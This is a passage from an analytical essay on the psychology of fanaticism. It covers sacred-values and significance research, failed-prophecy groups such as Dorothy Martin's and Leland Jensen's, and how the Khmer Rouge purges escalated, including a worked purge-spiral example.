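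The men in the other study, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, were Pakistani supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. They rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values, and they answered faster about the sacred ones.

The inferior frontal gyrus was among the brain regions that were less active when these men considered sacred values. Pretus and colleagues, however, found its left side more active for sacred values in their Moroccan sample, and took this as a sign that the participants were retrieving moral rules. The later study suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because previous participants only looked at statements, whereas these men rated their willingness to fight. But the Moroccan sample did the same rating task, so that can't explain the conflict between these two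 studies. Neither study scanned a comparison group of people without radical views. The scans are therefore weak support for the idea that devoted people follow rules without calculating.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the Pakistani men invented figures for the average willingness to fight in Barcelona's Pakistani community, which they presented as real. When the supposed average was two points below a man's own rating, he tended to lower his rating, by about as much for sacred values as for ordinary ones. This happened even though hearing that their community was less willing to fight for a sacred value made the men angrier. They gave their new ratings straight after the scan, so the effect may have been brief, and nothing suggests that they gave up the values themselves. Still, opinion within a militant's own community may influence how he pursues his cause where money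 and argument fail.

### The need to matter

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his collaborators start from a personal need, which brings them closer to Hoffer. They argue that people want to matter, and *From Oppression to Violence* lists three events that can set off this quest for significance: losing it, for instance through humiliation; fearing its loss; and seeing a chance to gain a lot of it, perhaps as a hero or martyr. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* explains that the need leads to violence only when a person also has a narrative that presents violence as the way to matter, and usually a network of people who endorse it. When the need for significance dominates, it suppresses other needs that normally hold people back, such as safety.

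The systematic review *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* finds good evidence that a loss of significance is fairly common among radical offenders, but it is also common among people who never harm anyone. Since almost everybody has lost some standing, fears losing it or hopes to gain more, the theory risks explaining every case after the fact.

The two accounts differ on what might lead militants to stop. If violence is a route to significance, a respected job or a peaceful role in the community might replace it. If the cause is sacred, the same offer may look like a bribe and make them more hostile. When a movement compromises its doctrine, someone who mainly wants to matter has reason to stay, provided that the movement still gives them status, while a devoted actor should leave or turn on the leaders. The fighters who would choose their values over their group fit the devoted actor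 account, whereas the effect of the ball game fits Kruglanski's account better.

Both explanations may be right about different people, or about different stages of the same person's life. *The abortion divide* describes research in which losing significance led people to identify more strongly with a group, and this identification accounted for the link between the loss and radicalization. Humiliation could start radicalization in this way, and devotion could sustain it later.

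A much larger comparison complicates both accounts. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries, mostly supporters of a governing party or adherents of Islam. They took the 12 factors that an earlier meta-analysis had linked most strongly to willingness to use violence for a cause, and tested which still mattered after allowing for the others. Identity fusion had headed the earlier list, with a correlation of 0.52, but it now mattered much less than three other factors:

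- moral neutralization, or finding justifications for violence
- obsessive passion, a rigid commitment that a person feels unable to control
- perceived discrimination against one's group

The first two also predicted violent intentions among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, while discrimination was a weaker and less certain predictor. Once the researchers knew these three things about people, knowing which cause they supported added little to the prediction, so Hoffer and Rokeach were right to look for a common psychology.

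Moral neutralization is perhaps too close to the outcome to explain much, since people who think violence is justified will be readier to use it. Bélanger and colleagues also did not measure sacred values or the need for significance directly, and a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. Still, their results suggest that fusion and sacred values may explain why someone would suffer for a cause, while killing for it also requires a belief that the killing is permissible.

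### Conviction without fanaticism

Philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is always bad. The American abolitionist John Brown killed five supporters of slavery in 1856 with his sons' help and led an armed raid on a federal arsenal in 1859. Quassim Cassam defines fanatics partly by their perverted ideals, so he would not count people with good ends as fanatics. Heather Battaly thinks fanaticism can be good or bad depending on its object and context. Katsafanas (2024) rejects both views in *What's so bad about fanaticism?* and argues that the fault lies in the fanatic's psychology.

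Katsafanas begins with devotion, which he defines as a commitment that no argument would dislodge and that its holder is disposed to keep that way. A devoted person may listen to objections and think about them, but does not stake the commitment on the outcome. Parents are often devoted to their children in this sense, and Katsafanas sees nothing wrong with it. A person is fanatical to the extent that four further things are true:

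- They hold one or more sacred values.
- They need to treat the value as sacred in order to preserve their identity.
- They feel that its sacred status is under threat unless other people widely accept it.
- They identify with a group defined by shared commitment to it.

The second and third conditions, which Katsafanas calls fragility, make fanaticism harmful because they lead the fanatic to experience mere disagreement as an attack. Katsafanas compares this to a lover who can't bear it when others don't think his beloved is superior to everyone else. A fanatic may still do good, as a paranoid person may sometimes spot a real danger, but Katsafanas thinks devotion could usually achieve the same without the intolerance. Battaly could reply that some injustices end only when fanatics fight them. Katsafanas accepts that this is possible but says it would need a substantial argument.

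It is harder to decide when a sense of threat is exaggerated. Brown thought that only bloodshed would end slavery, and the Civil War did not prove him wrong. Katsafanas says his argument does not depend on whether Brown was a fanatic, but anyone applying the definition to a living person would have to judge whether that person's sense of threat was exaggerated, probably while disagreeing with their politics.

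The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong. In 2005, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that ordinary people with stronger moral convictions about public issues wanted more social and physical distance from those who disagreed with them. Some intolerance seems to come with conviction itself, so the boundary between Katsafanas's devoted person and his fanatic is probably gradual.

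Martin Luther King was deeply committed to his cause but was not an ideological fanatic. In 1963 he wrote from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, to eight white clergymen who had criticised the protests there. He was certain that segregation was unjust and was willing to go to prison for opposing it, and after some initial disappointment he accepted the label of extremist. But he rejected violence, answered his critics point by point, and explained that the protests were meant to make the city negotiate. He had the certainty and readiness to sacrifice that are part of ideological fanaticism, but not the hatred of an out-group or the willingness to use any means that it also requires.

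No argument for segregation would have changed King's mind, and it is hard to see why one should have. Refusing to revise a goal is therefore not a fault in itself. It becomes dangerous when the goal is bad and nobody else can resist it. A devoted ruler with mistaken goals would be as unmoved by argument as a fanatical one, but might leave critics alone, so they could persuade other people.

### Do fanatics overlook mistakes in general?

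John Brown's contemporaries often called him a monomaniac, which then meant someone who was irrational about one subject but behaved normally in most others. On this view, a fanatic's judgment fails only where the cause is involved. The alternative view is that fanatics are worse than other people at noticing mistakes of any kind, which is partly why they hold on to their doctrine.

Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, tested the second possibility with a task unrelated to politics. Participants judged which of two patches contained more dots and said how confident they were. People with more radical views, as measured by questionnaires on political attitudes, judged the dots about as well as others but had poorer metacognition, meaning that their confidence distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers.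 They also lowered their confidence less when further evidence showed they were wrong. The results appeared in a first sample of 381 people and a second of 417.

Related studies have had similar results. In 2020 Lion Schulz and the same three researchers found that more dogmatic people were less likely to ask for additional information before making a similar visual judgment. The review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes research in which people with poor metacognition on a perceptual task were particularly unlikely to be swayed by majority opinion on issues they had moral convictions about. These studies extend the original finding but do not replicate it exactly. Their participants were also members of the public, and people who score high on a dogmatism questionnaire may not resemble people who would carry out a bombing.

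There is also evidence for the monomania view. *What Sustains Wars* reports that far-right supporters in the United States and Europe were more willing to share misinformation when it concerned their sacred values, regardless of how familiar the issue was, and that fact-checks made little difference. Perhaps committed people are slightly worse than others at noticing errors in general, and much worse when the errors concern their cause. Someone like that could run a railway or an army competently, correcting mistakes along the way, and still fail to recognise that the doctrine it served was wrong.

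## What do believers do when events prove them wrong?

Some doctrines predict an event on a specific date, which gives believers an unusually clear chance to notice a mistake. Researchers call it disconfirmation when an event plainly contradicts what a group predicted or believed. For decades, the best-known evidence on disconfirmation came from a small group near Chicago that expected flying saucers in December 1954. Recent archival work suggests that the famous account of that group is largely wrong.

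### The saucers that never came

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

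The psychologists told the story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), where they called Martin "Marian Keech". The believers waited through the night, but no saucer landed. Early in the morning Martin reported a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press to share the news.

Festinger and his colleagues explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they hold beliefs that contradict each other. Someone who has given up a career for a prophecy can't easily abandon it, and can't deny that the day passed quietly either. One way to ease the discomfort is to win converts, because a belief seems more credible when more people share it. The psychologists expected conviction and recruiting to increase only under five conditions, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins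 (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, set out:

- Members hold the belief deeply, and it affects what they do.
- They have committed themselves by actions that are hard to undo.
- The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
- The evidence that it failed is undeniable.
- Members have support from fellow believers.

### Kelly's archival study

Festinger's argument depends on the group having made little effort to recruit until its prophecy failed. Using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and 1950s UFO magazines, Kelly (2025) found in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that Martin's group had been recruiting for months before then. In April 1954, Martin wrote down messages instructing her to spread the news and look for followers. In August, Laughead sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none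 of them had published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in October. Martin also tried to win over local high-school students, which annoyed parents and the police.

The psychologists classified similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists counted this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented it as an example of vigorous recruiting. They had a reason for the distinction, because by then the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected. Some of Kelly's evidence of recruiting "before" the failure dates from 18 and 19 December, so it doesn't count against the psychologists, but the evidence from April to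 early December does.

The observers influenced the group they were studying. Martin revered Riecken as "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of God. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him outside, where Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. He gave this speech, which sounds like strong evidence for dissonance theory, to comfort a psychologist who was pretending to waver. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, began writing, and produced the message about the cancelled flood.

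Another observer, Liz Williams, won the Laugheads' trust by inventing a dream in which a glowing man saved her from a flood. She later faked messages from space for another member. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laughead children, Williams told her about the secret study and urged her to stop investigating. Martin took the mysterious arrival of Williams and another observer as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

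The group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting. Martin fled the Chicago area because she was threatened with commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads fought to keep custody of their children. Festinger and his colleagues blamed these legal troubles for ending the movement and insisted that its leaders' faith was unshaken, but Kelly thinks the belief itself had died. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

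Kelly calls this a recantation, but it is an odd one, because Martin denied having expected something she had plainly expected, and Laughead moved the rescue to a place where nobody could check it. Believers often protect a prophecy in these ways. The better evidence for Kelly's view is that Martin and Laughead stopped preaching the prophecy. Martin taught for decades afterward as "Sister Thedra", and her followers filled 24 volumes with her teachings, which contain no defense of the flood prophecy or its cancellation.

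Festinger's own accounts also conflict. In 1956 he and his colleagues wrote that only 8 of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely".

The case is now close to useless as evidence in either direction. The observers revived the group's faith when it was weakest, and the threat of legal action helped scatter the members soon afterwards, so nobody can know what they would have done if left alone.

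### Does Kelly overreach?

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. An earlier article, *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), criticized scholars for judging Festinger's theory only by whether disappointed believers recruit others.

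Kelly's paper contains an answer to Gulyas. Festinger and his colleagues treated Christ's failure to return in 1844 as a refutation of the sect that had predicted his return, not of Christianity. By the same standard, the events of 1954 refuted Martin's prophecy but not the existence of aliens. This is a fair reading of the original theory, but Martin revised her commitments very little, since she dropped one message and kept her trust in the source that had supplied it.

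Supporters of dissonance theory also reply that it never implied that belief always intensifies, or that it does so permanently. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post on QOSHE co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, makes this point and refers back to the five conditions. This defence protects the theory but narrows its claims. A few days of enthusiasm would not account for the growth of early Christianity, which Festinger and his colleagues hoped to help explain.

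A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong forum discussion, pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team are a better example of the mechanism than Martin was, because they made a prediction, saw it fail, reinterpreted the evidence and then campaigned successfully to spread their theory. Ordinary ambition could explain their behaviour just as well.

### What laboratory research still supports

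Most research on dissonance is not about prophecy. In a classic 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell the next participant that a boring task was interesting. Those who received $1 later rated the task more favourably than those who received $20. The larger sum was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 seemed to persuade themselves that they had meant what they said. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Dissonance* that later researchers came to regard free choice as essential to the effect.

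*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this on almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries. Some students were reminded that they were free to refuse, then wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. Others were told to write it, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Students in both fee groups moved about one point on a nine-point scale towards the view they had defended, with no detectable difference between those given a choice and those given none.

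The students who argued against their own opinion also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote on the neutral topic. This fits dissonance theory, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis, and the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Critics object that even the students who were instructed felt fairly free, and that those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) answered that the critics had devised these explanations after seeing the results.

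One older experiment comes closer to a failed prophecy. The QOSHE post describes a 1975 study by Daniel Batson in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article then expressed a stronger belief in Jesus's divinity. But a questionnaire can't show whether people would still feel that way a year later, or after losing a job over it.

People tend to bring their attitudes into line with what they have said and done. The experiments offer much weaker support for the claim that people become more convinced of a belief when events contradict it.

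### Later field studies

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first follow-up in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal group, which they called the Church of the True Word, whose prophet "Mrs. Shepard" seemed to have foretold a nuclear attack. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July, and 103 stayed underground for 42 days. When they came out, Mrs. Shepard asked whether they had had victory, and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" The group concluded that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world. They didn't try to win converts, though the press gave them plenty of opportunities.

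Kelly cites this as a case in which members neither stayed convinced nor recruited others after the failure. He is right about the recruiting, but Balch and colleagues report that testimonies and follow-up interviews showed the members' beliefs were still firm.

Jehovah's Witnesses have predicted the end of the world several times. Joseph Zygmunt, who reviewed their history in 1970, found that they recruited less after their predictions failed. Richard Singelenberg found in 1989 that the failed expectation that the world would end in 1975 had harmed recruiting among Dutch Witnesses. Both results count against Festinger's claim that believers recruit more after a prophecy fails. But the movement recovered from each disappointment and still sends its members from door to door.

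In 1980 Robert Balch and two colleagues joined a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana, to observe it about a month before its leader, a chiropractor called Leland Jensen, expected a nuclear war. Jensen predicted that the war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April. Roughly 150 people in four states planned to take shelter, and some had taken on large debts to prepare. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions, yet when no war came, its members became discouraged and stopped recruiting.

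In the main shelter, 5:55 passed almost without comment. A large group went out to a restaurant that evening and nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, and later admitted he had been "grasping at straws". He urged his followers to teach as never before and brought a box of his books for them to hand out, but no one took any. About 80 people had attended the feast on the eve of the predicted war. Only 36 came to the next one, on 16 May, and 11 came on 27 September.

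Attendance fell much faster than belief. Some of those 80 people had been friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen, and others were exhausted. After six months, Balch and colleagues could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in him, although three of them had been central figures. The outlying groups fared much worse. Every member in Arkansas left, and only about five people remained in Colorado and Wyoming.

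Balch and colleagues think that a group's circumstances when its prediction fails matter more than individual psychology. Mrs. Shepard's followers were together in shelters linked by an intercom, so they could hear an official explanation quickly. Jensen's followers were scattered and had to rely on rumour. The researchers classed Martin's group with Shepard's, but that comparison has lost its value now that Riecken's part in Martin's explanation is known. The contrast between Missoula and the distant branches still supports their view, though some of Jensen's keenest followers had moved to Missoula to be near him.

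Researchers returned to the sect repeatedly over the next 16 years. By 1995 Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, had made twenty predictions, including a comet strike and several nuclear attacks on New York. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) found that the two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. They issued new press releases after each failure and called for more recruiting, and Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". Ordinary members increasingly protected themselves by treating each prediction as doubtful in advance. They got on with their lives while remaining loyal to Jensen and the faith.

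Perhaps the difference arose because only the leaders had publicly staked their reputations. The people with the most influence over a movement's doctrine may therefore be the slowest to learn from its failures, although Jensen's followers could ignore him.

### Do groups usually survive?

Hardly anyone now thinks recruiting is the normal response to a failed prophecy, but scholars still disagree about whether groups survive at all. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that they generally do, and that times of testing tend to strengthen them. Outsiders see the prediction as what the group is organised around, but for members it is only one part of a whole system of beliefs, rituals and friendships. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson also concluded that many groups outlive a failed prophecy, though he warned against relying on Martin's group, partly because so many of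 its members were undercover researchers.

Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the group most often dies, and that survivorship bias misled Melton and Dawson. This is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose that 100 groups predict the end of the world, and 80 collapse within a year. Researchers later find 10 of the 20 survivors, which still hold meetings and publish magazines, but only 4 of the 80 collapsed groups. They conclude that 71% of groups survive, when the true figure is 20%.

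Kelly also checked the cases his opponents relied on. He found that two of Melton's five examples of surviving groups had disintegrated immediately, one had suffered severe losses, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor, though his own source described it as defunct.

These are serious errors, but Kelly hasn't shown that a failed prophecy is fatal to a group, because small new groups often die without one. Local flying-saucer clubs in the 1950s commonly broke up over personal quarrels, some within months. Kelly would have to compare groups whose prophecies failed with similar groups that never set a date. His other main finding may be more useful. Groups that base a prediction on an accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better afterwards than groups that depend on one person's revelations. When a prediction fails, believers can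 decide that they misread scripture and go on trusting it, but a group that relied on a psychic has less reason to trust its only source.

### Repairing a failed prediction

Groups that survive have to explain what went wrong. Melton thinks explanations last longest when believers reinterpret the visible event they expected as an invisible one. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no baby came and she soon died. Her follower George Turner declared that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven.

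Perhaps 50,000 Americans followed William Miller in expecting Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When Christ did not appear, Miller admitted his error. But Hiram Edson, one of his followers, came to believe that Christ had entered the inner sanctuary of a heavenly temple on that date instead of coming to earth. Those who agreed with Edson kept Miller's calculation of the date but changed their view of what had happened, and they became the Seventh-day Adventists.

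Setting a new date is the simplest response to a failed prediction, but also the riskiest. Turner predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when the year passed. A rival, John Wroe, replaced him. Wroe said that Shiloh would come after a period of testing with no fixed length. Miller's followers also accepted each new date in smaller numbers.

Some groups blame their members. One of Jensen's followers said they had all made a mistake and had not been ready for the war because "spiritually none of us were strong enough". Jensen described the failed date as a test that separated the sheep from the goats, so anyone who left had failed it. An explanation like this lets believers treat the departure of doubters as evidence for the doctrine.

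Others deny that they prophesied the event. Mrs. Shepard's church reviewed its recorded prophecies and decided that none of them had foretold an imminent attack. Chase said he couldn't be a false prophet because he had never claimed to be a prophet. Prophecies came from God, he said, while his predictions were his own fallible calculations.

In every case the group revised something, usually a date or an interpretation, to preserve the authority behind it. Groups that do this repeatedly may become harder to correct, because they learn to make claims that no event could contradict.

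### Communists after 1956, QAnon after January 2021

Secular movements make similar adjustments. Western communists had for years dismissed reports of Stalin's crimes as capitalist lies. In February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev confirmed many of them in a speech to party delegates, and in November Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The British party shrank from about 33,000 members at the start of 1956 to fewer than 25,000 two years later. The American party, which prosecutions and blacklists had already weakened, fell from roughly 20,000 to about 3,000. The Italian party lost around 200,000 of its two million members, but won about the same share of the vote in 1958 as in 1953.

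Italian communists had their own unions, clubs and town councils, so leaving the party could mean leaving a whole social world. This probably helped the party keep its members, much as close ties helped Jensen's group in Missoula. Many of those who did leave kept more of their beliefs than their resignations might suggest. When the historian E. P. Thompson left the British party in 1956, he had changed his mind about the party and the Soviet Union but not about socialism, which he continued to argue for. The British party's membership was back to its old level by the mid-1960s, presumably in part because younger recruits had never had to defend Stalin.

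QAnon followers believed that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers and would soon order mass arrests. Many expected the arrests by 20 January 2021, but Joe Biden became president that day and the arrests had not happened. Some followers said they had been fooled, and one leading promoter told people to go back to their lives. Others moved the date to 4 March, which was inauguration day until the 1930s.

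The Public Religion Research Institute, a polling organisation, classed 14% of Americans as QAnon believers in March 2021 and 23% in 2023. The rise does not show that the failed prediction strengthened anyone's faith, because the pollsters questioned different people each time and did not mention QAnon or the missed date. They asked whether people agreed with statements about a Satanic elite, a coming storm and the need for patriotic violence. Someone who had dropped the prediction, or had never heard it, could still agree with all three.

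Neither the communist parties nor the promoters of QAnon could stop disappointed followers from leaving. Revolutionary governments had more power over doubters, and some responded to failure with purges.

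## Why did the Khmer Rouge and other revolutionary regimes grow more extreme in power?

Before they took power, Cambodia's communists expected few enemies. According to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor, their line was that more than 95% of Cambodians could serve the revolution in some way and fewer than 5% were reactionaries. The Communist Party of Kampuchea, whose members became known as the Khmer Rouge, won the civil war in April 1975. By November 1978, roughly a fifth of the population had died and the party was arresting members of its own Standing Committee, the small group that ran the country.

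### The evacuation of the cities

Khmer Rouge troops entered Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and immediately ordered everyone to leave for the countryside. They emptied the other towns too. Locard (2005), in *State Violence in Democratic Kampuchea (1975–1979) and Retribution (1979–2004)*, thinks they did this mainly for security, because they had too few people to control the cities. Khieu Samphan, who became head of state in 1976, told Locard that the leaders had expected a huge CIA plot, and that any soldier of the defeated republic might have been a spy. Locard calls this fear a fantasy. The leaders had better grounds for fearing that Vietnam's communists wanted to control the Cambodian revolution, and they thought that only immediate collectivisation would prevent it.

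The party abolished money and closed markets, schools and hospitals. It also kept its existence secret. According to Heder (2026), in *Kampuchea China Economic Relations*, it governed from behind a front until late September 1977. Ordinary people knew their rulers only as Angkar, "the organisation".

The Khmer Rouge regime was extreme from its first day, and its list of enemies grew afterwards. The party first targeted officials, merchants and monks of the old order, then people who fell ill, ran away or seemed to complain. Finally, Locard writes, it went after "enemies of the future", people who might one day adopt counter-revolutionary ideas. Nobody could disprove this accusation, because it was about what they might think later.

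### Three tons of rice per hectare

On 12 August 1975 Khieu Samphan claimed that Cambodia would have enough food within a year or two and be able to export some of its products. Country Studies' *The Economy under the Khmer Rouge, 1975-79* notes that China and Vietnam had collectivised farming over several years, while Cambodia did it hastily and without preparation. A Four-Year Plan in 1976 called for an average of three tons of rice per hectare, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes as far more than the country had ever produced. DC-Cam's *Between Projected Increasing Rice Yields and Mass Hunger* gives the planned harvests as 5.56 million tons in 1977 and 6.27 million in 1978.

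People starved instead. Local officials who admitted to a poor harvest could look like saboteurs, while those who reported a good one had to hand over rice that the villagers needed to eat. In 1977 the party honoured three poor districts for their work on the three-ton plan, and DC-Cam's *Honorary Red Flag Letter to the Central Committee, 1977* (1977) notes approvingly that much of their rice went to the state. In its *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018), the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a United Nations-backed tribunal, found that people in one of these districts, Tram Kak, had died of hunger, overwork and untreated illness. The other two districts were in the Eastern and Western Zones, and the party executed many cadres (officials and organisers) from both zones in 1978.

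The Khmer Rouge taught that the right political consciousness would produce the planned harvest. When the harvest fell short, its leaders could conclude either that the plan was impossible or that some people had the wrong consciousness. In a December 1976 report, they wrote of a sickness inside the party and of hidden microbes that would do great damage unless someone found them. Leland Jensen's followers in Montana had also blamed themselves when the nuclear war they expected didn't happen, saying they had been spiritually too weak, but unlike people under the Khmer Rouge, they could stop coming to meetings.

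### S-21 and the purge of the zones

The party sent its most important suspects to S-21, a secret prison in a former Phnom Penh school, run for most of its existence by a man known as Duch. The ECCC's *S-21 Security Centre*, part of an indictment, alleges that the prison held at least 12,273 people. Of these, 5,609 were soldiers of the revolutionary army and 4,371 were party cadres, so about four in five came from the regime's own ranks. Another 876 were there because of a relative. *Memo From Judge Revises S-21 Prisoner Total to Over 15,000* (Ford, 2016) reports that an investigating judge raised the count to 15,101 after a review of more than 13,000 documents. The tribunal's 2018 judgement found that the staff had executed at least 11,742 people.

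Arrests came in waves. Koy Thuon, a senior party figure from the old North Zone, was arrested in January 1977 and confessed to leading a "traitorous network". Of the 360 people from his former zone who were sent to S-21 over the whole period, more than 80 arrived in February 1977. Another 1,165 came from the Eastern Zone, on the Vietnamese border, nearly 500 of them in June 1978, the month its leader, Sao Phim, killed himself. Ruos Nhim, who ran the Northwest, was also sent to S-21 that June, and Vorn Vet of the Standing Committee followed in November.

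The war with Vietnam grew alongside the purges. The two armies had clashed since May 1975. At first the Khmer Rouge expelled ethnic Vietnamese civilians under agreements with Hanoi, but the ECCC found that from April 1977 the policy was to destroy them as a group. Vietnam launched a full invasion in December 1978. Duch testified that on 2 or 3 January 1979 Nuon Chea, the party's deputy leader, ordered him to kill all remaining prisoners. Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh on 7 January.

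Estimates of excess deaths under the Khmer Rouge, meaning deaths beyond those expected in normal times, range from 741,000 to 3.3 million, and the highest comes from the government that Vietnam installed. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, simulated Cambodia's population many times, varying the uncertain figures for births, deaths and migration, and found a median of 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21% of the population, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.8 million. A demographic report for the tribunal put the total at 1.75 to 2.2 million, of whom 800,000 to 1.3 million died violently, according to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010). S-21 accounts for a very small share of the dead on any of these estimates, and its files show how the party destroyed its own members but contain much less about the villagers who starved.

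### The arithmetic of a purge

Interrogators at S-21 beat prisoners, gave them electric shocks and half-suffocated them until the prisoners gave a satisfactory confession. The ECCC states that a confession was unacceptable if it didn't name another traitor. Duch had also told his staff to establish that prisoners had links with the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam, so the interrogators knew most of what a prisoner was supposed to confess before they questioned him.

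Such a system can create a purge spiral, in which each round of punishment produces more suspects. Suppose the police arrest 100 people, each names ten others under torture, and the police arrest one in eight of those named. The second round has 100 × 10 × 1/8 = 125 people, and every later round is 1.25 times the size of the one before. If the police arrest only one in twelve, each round is about 0.83 times the size of the last and the purge dies out.

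| | One in eight arrested | One in twelve arrested |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 100 | 100 |
| Second round | 125 | 83 |
| Ten rounds after the first | 931 | 16 |
| Total arrested by then | 4,257 | 519 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a small difference in suspicion can have a large effect. The purge would grow at the same rate even if there had never been a traitor, and it does not require anyone to become more fanatical between the first round and the tenth. An outside threat or a bad harvest could push a regime across the threshold by making officials slightly more willing to believe accusations.

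A real purge can't grow like this forever, because prisoners start to repeat the same names and the police run out of people to arrest. Cambodia's purge also depended on its leaders' decisions. Duch said that S-21 had no general right to arrest people, and that he usually received lists of incoming prisoners from Nuon Chea or from Son Sen, the security chief. The leaders could therefore have lowered the arrest rate at any time. But each confession gave them further evidence of a conspiracy, and they had set up the system so that no prisoner could provide evidence against it. Duch told his own trial in 2009 that he had thought the confessions were at most about 40% true, yet he kept annotating them and sending them to his superiors.

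### Criticism that could not reach the doctrine

The Khmer Rouge demanded constant self-criticism, which might seem to make a party unusually good at correcting itself. *Converts, not ideologues?* (Path and Kanavou, 2015) draws on notebooks in which cadres recorded their "lifestyle meetings", where they confessed their own faults and pointed out their comrades'. The party wanted groups of three to meet every day after work and larger units to meet weekly.

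The faults were departures from the party line, such as pity, attachment to family or love of comfort. One member at the foreign ministry confessed that he had felt sorry for a colleague who turned out to be a "traitor" and had hesitated to arrest him. He also criticised himself for paying too much attention to the three-ton rice target and too little to hidden enemies. No one in the quoted sessions asked whether the target was achievable.

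The notebooks of Division 170, an army unit in the Eastern Zone, show its criticism meetings getting worse. In February 1977 the leadership complained that units were "relaxing" their criticism. By that autumn soldiers and cooks were accusing one another of keeping dirty kitchens and wearing hats while eating. In November the charges included playing chess and leaving fish bones on plates. Defending oneself and keeping quiet both counted as further offences. The party had some idea of what these meetings were producing, since a committee chair noted that some cadres had reformed out of fear and not conviction.

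Fear also gave local cadres good reason to go further than their orders, whatever they believed. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *“Smashing” Internal Enemies* quotes a popular slogan that it was better to arrest ten people by mistake than to leave one guilty person free. An official who spared a suspect might become a suspect himself, while arresting an innocent man put him in little danger. Path and Kanavou argue that those who survived this process became the purges' strongest supporters.

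The top leaders held their own criticism sessions once a month, and nobody there feared arrest as a result. Nuon Chea recalled inviting his colleagues to criticise him, but very few except Pol Pot dared to. These leaders could have changed the policy, but they had the least experience of being contradicted.

### What ended the purges in China, the Soviet Union and France

In China, Mao Zedong had already dismissed a senior official for reporting failure. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao tried to industrialise the country and collectivise its farms at great speed, and famine followed. By early 1959 he had begun to moderate the policy. At a party conference in Lushan that July, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter criticising the Leap. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng as the head of an anti-party group and dismissed him. The party then labelled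 more than three million people "right opportunists", and officials competed to prove their loyalty by reporting impossible grain figures. The worst year of the famine followed. Estimates of the total death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

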